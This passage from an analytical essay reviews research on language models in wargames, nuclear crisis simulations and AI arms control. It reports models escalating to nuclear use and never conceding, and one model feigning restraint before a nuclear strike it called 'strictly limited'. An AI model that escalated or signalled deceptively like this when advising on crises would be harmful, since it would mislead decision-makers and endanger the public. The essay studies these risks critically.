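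The models did much worse at simulating how people reach decisions. Members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they must discuss their choices, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did, which is a serious failure in a method for studying human decisions. GPT-3.5 also became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the president's orders to protect American lives first, then the ships, and to avoid escalation were added.

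These models are now obsolete, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to produce better discussions. Snow Globe's personalities did give noticeably different advice, but its designers used them as advisers, not as simulated teams.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little better than chance, if at all.

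This is a harsh test, because only one group of students played each country or organisation, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. The models' explanations may be more informative. They emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, which resembles the overly rational Russia in the Arctic game.

Some critics think even a close match would not justify replacing people. Responding to studies of nuclear escalation by AI models, Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models produce data about the models, not about the human judgment that wargames exist to study. In Defense One, Worman and Rooney warn that using AI to impersonate an enemy leader risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". In *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) treat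 a wargame as an immersive thought experiment in which players draw on their own knowledge to understand the situation. On that view, a game without human players would not produce the thinking it was meant to produce.

The objection is convincing when a wargame is meant to explain why leaders escalate or how officials debate and reach a decision, but less so when a planner wants to find weaknesses in a plan. An AI opponent that finds a real weakness is useful even if its reasoning differs from a Russian general's, provided that people can verify the weakness. And if leaders come to rely on advice from language models, data on those models will also be evidence about one influence on decisions in a real crisis.

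So far the evidence favours integrating AI selectively, as Barzashka proposes, over replacing people with it entirely, but much of that evidence comes from old models or small trials. A fairer test would compare current models with a large sample of officials, and compare those officials with a second sample to show how much people differ.

### Standards and accountability

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summary of her article *Wargames & AI: A dangerous mix that needs ethical oversight*, Barzashka's central claim is that the benefits of combining AI with human wargames depend on ethical standards, accountability and oversight. This extends to AI the concern with integrity that she and Banks raised in 2021.

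She wrote both 2023 articles while running Strand Analytica, so she stood to gain if defence ministries came to see AI-assisted games as a source of advantage. That is a good reason to want independent evidence of the advantage. Her call for oversight seems less self-interested, since rules usually add to a vendor's costs, although they can also favour firms that already comply. Critics such as Compton and colleagues have interests too, since they work at a college that has run wargames since 1887.

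The experiments revealed specific problems for oversight to address, such as unstable rulings, factual errors and moves that nobody can explain. There may also be a moral problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis from Emery, who studied RAND's Cold War games, that highly abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to escalate because they hide the human and ethical consequences of conflict. The evidence for this is limited, but replacing human players with AI does remove people who might have felt the moral seriousness of a decision.

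The Bulletin's summary leaves open who should be accountable. The game's director seems the best choice for most purposes, because the director decides what the AI may do and can overrule it. A vendor should answer for its claims about the software's reliability, and the officials who commissioned the game should answer for how they use the findings. But an official who wants a convenient result could ask for a small change to the AI's prompt, which would alter the opponent in every game and be much harder to notice than a new rule. The escalation penalty in the Arctic game shows how much a prompt may matter.

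Other researchers have proposed standards that would make such changes easier to spot. CSIS recommends keeping an inventory of prompts. Wolfe would require an AI adversary to record, on each turn, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Such a record would help, although a model can write a convincing explanation that had little to do with its choice. Epstein proposes that every AI-judged exercise publish an "adjudication statement" on how it reached its rulings, and recommends reporting how often the judge gives inconsistent rulings and how many rulings support each conclusion.

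Many defence wargames are secret, so publication will often be impossible. An outside reviewer with a security clearance could still rerun the AI's rulings from the saved record, with the same dice rolls, and see which conclusions change. This would be far cheaper than bringing the players back for another game.

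## Deterrence, escalation and arms control

In 2020 the House of Commons Defence Committee held an inquiry into how the British government should conduct its review of security, defence and foreign policy. In written evidence quoted by King's College London, Barzashka called on the government to make "fundamental changes to the way it analyses strategic problems". She thought these were needed because Britain faced several adaptive opponents with long-term strategies for remaking the international order, not because of the pandemic.

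The House of Commons Defence Committee's *In Search of Strategy* (2020) also reports that Barzashka saw the Ministry of Defence's recent creation of a Defence Wargaming Centre and a Strategic Net Assessment Unit as a sign that it recognised the need for robust analysis. But it was unclear how far either body would take part in the review, and she thought the review could benefit from methods nobody was using. The committee then asked the government to explain what the two bodies would do and how it would challenge the assumptions behind its defence strategy.

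This was a modest success for Barzashka. The committee asked for an explanation but did not recommend more wargames. Air Marshal Edward Stringer later made a similar point, telling the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that British defence had not been continually re-evaluating its theory of winning.

Better analysis might not have changed the review much. A former official told the House of Commons Defence Committee in confidence that politicians often treat defence reviews as a search for compromises that satisfy as many interests as possible.

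### From assumption to strategy

That October, Barzashka and Timo Koster, a former Dutch ambassador and NATO official, described a fuller process in *Revitalize NATO's grand strategy*. NATO's main strategy document, the Strategic Concept, dated from 2010, and the allies were reluctant to reopen it because they disagreed about Russia and much else. Koster and Barzashka (2020) proposed a stage of "collective strategic analysis" before political negotiations. All thirty allies would take part, the analysis would connect premises to conclusions, and outsiders could audit it.

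The analysis would centre on a net assessment and on theories of success, meaning how each side expects to get what it wants. An ordinary threat assessment covers Russia's capabilities and perhaps its intentions. A net assessment would also cover NATO's, and would compare the two sides' theories of success. Koster and Barzashka did not think NATO should oppose Russia's aims in every circumstance. They followed the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that winning means gaining by one's own values, sometimes through bargaining or mutual accommodation.

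In a hypothetical example, several allies assume they can stop Russia from sabotaging undersea cables by publicly blaming it and immediately imposing sanctions. Analysts would first turn this assumption into a theory with separate premises: the allies can identify the culprit within days, all of them will agree to sanctions, the sanctions will hurt Russia more than the sabotage benefits it, and Russia will not respond with something worse. Each ally would also write down how it defines success. One might want the sabotage to end, while another might mainly want to avoid a war.

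The net assessment would then compare this theory with Russia's. If Russia expects the allies to quarrel over the evidence, the premise about agreement matters most, and the wargame should test it. Teams playing the allies might receive ambiguous evidence and have to decide on sanctions while a Russian team tries to divide them. If the allies agree only after several weeks in most games, the theory needs a different premise, such as sanctions that take effect automatically. Analysts would revise the theory and repeat the game with other players and scenarios. Koster and Barzashka stress that theories of success are not strategies. Governments would still have to negotiate the strategy, but they would know which assumptions it depended on and where their own aims were likely to conflict.

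The weakest step in Koster and Barzashka's argument is their proposed test. They argue that history alone cannot test a theory about future conflict, so analysts should also test it against collective human judgment, and they cite Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. But Tetlock identified good forecasters by scoring their predictions against what happened, which is impossible for players' judgments about a NATO-Russia war that never takes place. Repeated games are valuable because they can expose a premise that informed people reject or fail to act on, but "predictive power" seems too strong a term for what they provide.

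### What Barzashka has said about AI and stability

Barzashka does not appear to have published anything specifically about AI's effect on strategic stability or arms control. She comes closest in the December 2023 article summarised by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), where she predicts that those who combine AI with human wargaming will have an advantage in deterring or winning wars. Her biography for Only the Best Events lists nuclear deterrence, crisis escalation, and arms control transparency and verification among her research subjects, but includes no conclusions about AI.

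Strategic stability requires that neither of two nuclear-armed rivals has much incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. A state that believes its rival has gained an advantage may have more incentive to do either, so Barzashka's stated view leaves open whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. Her method implies only that researchers should turn claims about that risk into explicit theories and choose a design that suits each one.

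Three claims about AI and nuclear war need different study designs to test them: that AI models advise escalation, that leaders act differently when a rival uses AI, and that military AI gives states a reason to strike first.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games across seven crisis scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked from 30 actions, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the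 side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

Each model played 14 times, counting each game against a copy of itself as two. By Payne's percentages, Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or beyond in 12 of these, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

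GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited". An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

If the 14 appearances were independent, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (6 of 2,002 possible arrangements). But the deadlines came with different stories and stakes, so Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

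Others disagree about where the escalation comes from. Panda and Reddie blame the training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. The doubts officials express in private rarely appear in that data. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

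Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the game rather than from the AI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI plays two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The states avoided war when they set their own goals, and again after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

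League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say whether the source of the goals or the form of the moves mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying both.

The game's objectives seem a likely part of the explanation. A shortage of peaceful options cannot account for Payne's results, since his menu had eight concessions that no model used. Even if League and Dawson are right, their finding would not be very reassuring, because a government that consults an AI in a crisis will presumably state its goals, which is closer to the version of their game that ended in nuclear use. Training may also determine how a model pursues the goal it is given.

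RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* objects that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. It favours concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, in which the model is given doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises. This should produce more relevant options, but it makes the model's behaviour depend even more on what the researcher chooses to supply.

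Barzashka's standard is that a game's purpose determines the evidence it needs. By that standard, Payne's study is good evidence that these models could escalate under some conditions, but much weaker evidence of why. It also does not show what happens when a model advises a person, because Payne's models made the decisions themselves. To study that, the European Leadership Network recommends a better design, in which people play the same nuclear crisis with and without AI decision support. Researchers could then see whether officials follow escalatory advice, ignore it or become more cautious because of it.

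### A rival whose AI is unknown

In early 2023, before today's language models existed, CSIS studied how people respond to a rival's AI. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in which 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had integrated AI into its military and government. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or where. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted to escalate over three rounds.

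The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of diplomatic, economic and military measures, the overall pressure they applied, the parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or their estimates of nuclear risk. But in the last round, after Purple had launched large conventional strikes, players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response, which they defended as escalating to de-escalate. Those who knew preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

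Some of the players' reasoning was specific to AI. Several worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and make their advice worse. Those who knew about Purple's AI considered slowing the crisis by attacking the systems that supported its decisions, but wanted to spare the data centres, which often share power and telecommunications with civilians.

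CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy, but its study design cannot support that conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the study could only compare players who knew about the rival's AI capabilities with players who were uncertain about them. CSIS itself recommends adding a group whose rival has no AI. With 29 players, the study could also miss a fairly large effect, especially as the players in each group discussed the crisis together.

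The one statistically significant difference also needs caution. CSIS reports six main comparisons. If they were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). The result does suggest a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study, that ignorance of a rival's AI encourages conventional escalation. Because Purple escalated whatever the players did, the games cannot show whether restraint would have worked.

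### The incentive to strike first

A state's incentive to strike first depends partly on whether its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, which strategists call second-strike capability. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and a rival could destroy half of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 are still a strong deterrent. If AI helps the rival track the launchers and destroy 95, only five remain, and a missile defence that stops four out of five would let one through. The country now has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to fire even earlier.

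A 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review considers this and related dangers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes how AI could combine data from drones and undersea sensors to find mobile launchers and submarines. Faster conventional warfare might also lead governments to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or to let field commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI that detects missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of an American attack to be false, but an officer who trusted the computer more might have believed it.

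Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons, and armed forces test their systems and have little use for ones that fail. The US government promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. Another essay in the roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says AI could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis and reduce misperception, though it reports that the contributors are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

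Horowitz reconciles the two sides by considering how secure a state feels. A government that is confident it could retaliate has little reason to take risks with AI, but one that fears losing its forces may automate early warning or launch procedures despite the danger of accidents. Experience also matters, because people tend to trust a new technology too much while it is fashionable and may later trust it too little.

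This is a plausible theory, but Horowitz acknowledges that evidence on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems is scarce at best. Researchers can use the roundtable's arguments to identify the conditions under which AI would be dangerous, but not to estimate how likely those conditions are. A wargame in the style Barzashka recommends could test one part of the theory. Researchers would vary how much of its nuclear force each team expected to survive an attack, then offer the team an automated warning system that is faster but makes more mistakes. If Horowitz is right, the more vulnerable teams should accept it more often. A wargame can't establish whether AI can find submarines, which is a question for engineers and physicists.

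### Testing an agreement before negotiating it

Barzashka has not published a design for testing AI arms control, but her method suggests one. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study by the Institute for Security and Technology for the US State Department's arms control bureau, is a partial precedent. It proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of accidental war. According to the European Leadership Network, the project used a structured tabletop exercise to examine the risks of AI in nuclear command. The exercise was not an experiment, so it could not establish whether a measure would reduce escalation.

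Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement to prevent incidents at sea, is one candidate for such a test. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident would be less likely to start a war. The proposal's "theory of success", to use Koster and Barzashka's term, is that a government will hold back if its rival can explain an incident quickly and credibly.

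To test this, researchers could have two teams play a crisis in which one side's uncrewed boat sinks the other's patrol vessel. Half of the games, chosen at random, would include the agreement. In half of the games with the agreement and half of those without it, the boat would have malfunctioned. In the rest, its government would have ordered the attack. As in Payne's simulation, only the team that owns the boat would know which had happened.

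A good agreement should reduce retaliation after malfunctions without reducing it after deliberate attacks. If retaliation falls equally in both cases, aggressors can use the agreement as an excuse. If it falls in neither, the players probably don't believe the explanations, and negotiators might need to add a requirement, such as handing over the boat's data within a day. Language models could play inexpensive preliminary games to look for loopholes, but people would have to play the games that measure trust.

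The players should also come from the countries that would sign the agreement. CSIS recommends unofficial exercises between rival states, and American players guessing how Chinese officials would interpret an explanation are a poor substitute for those officials. Even with players from the right countries, the games could only compare versions of the agreement, not show that a government would sign one or keep to it.

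Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on the nuclear programmes Barzashka once studied. Her estimates of Iran's capacity relied on inspectors who could count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a government can change software soon after an inspector leaves. Wargame designers could let some teams cheat and see whether the others notice, but technical experts would first need to work out what an inspector could realistically detect.
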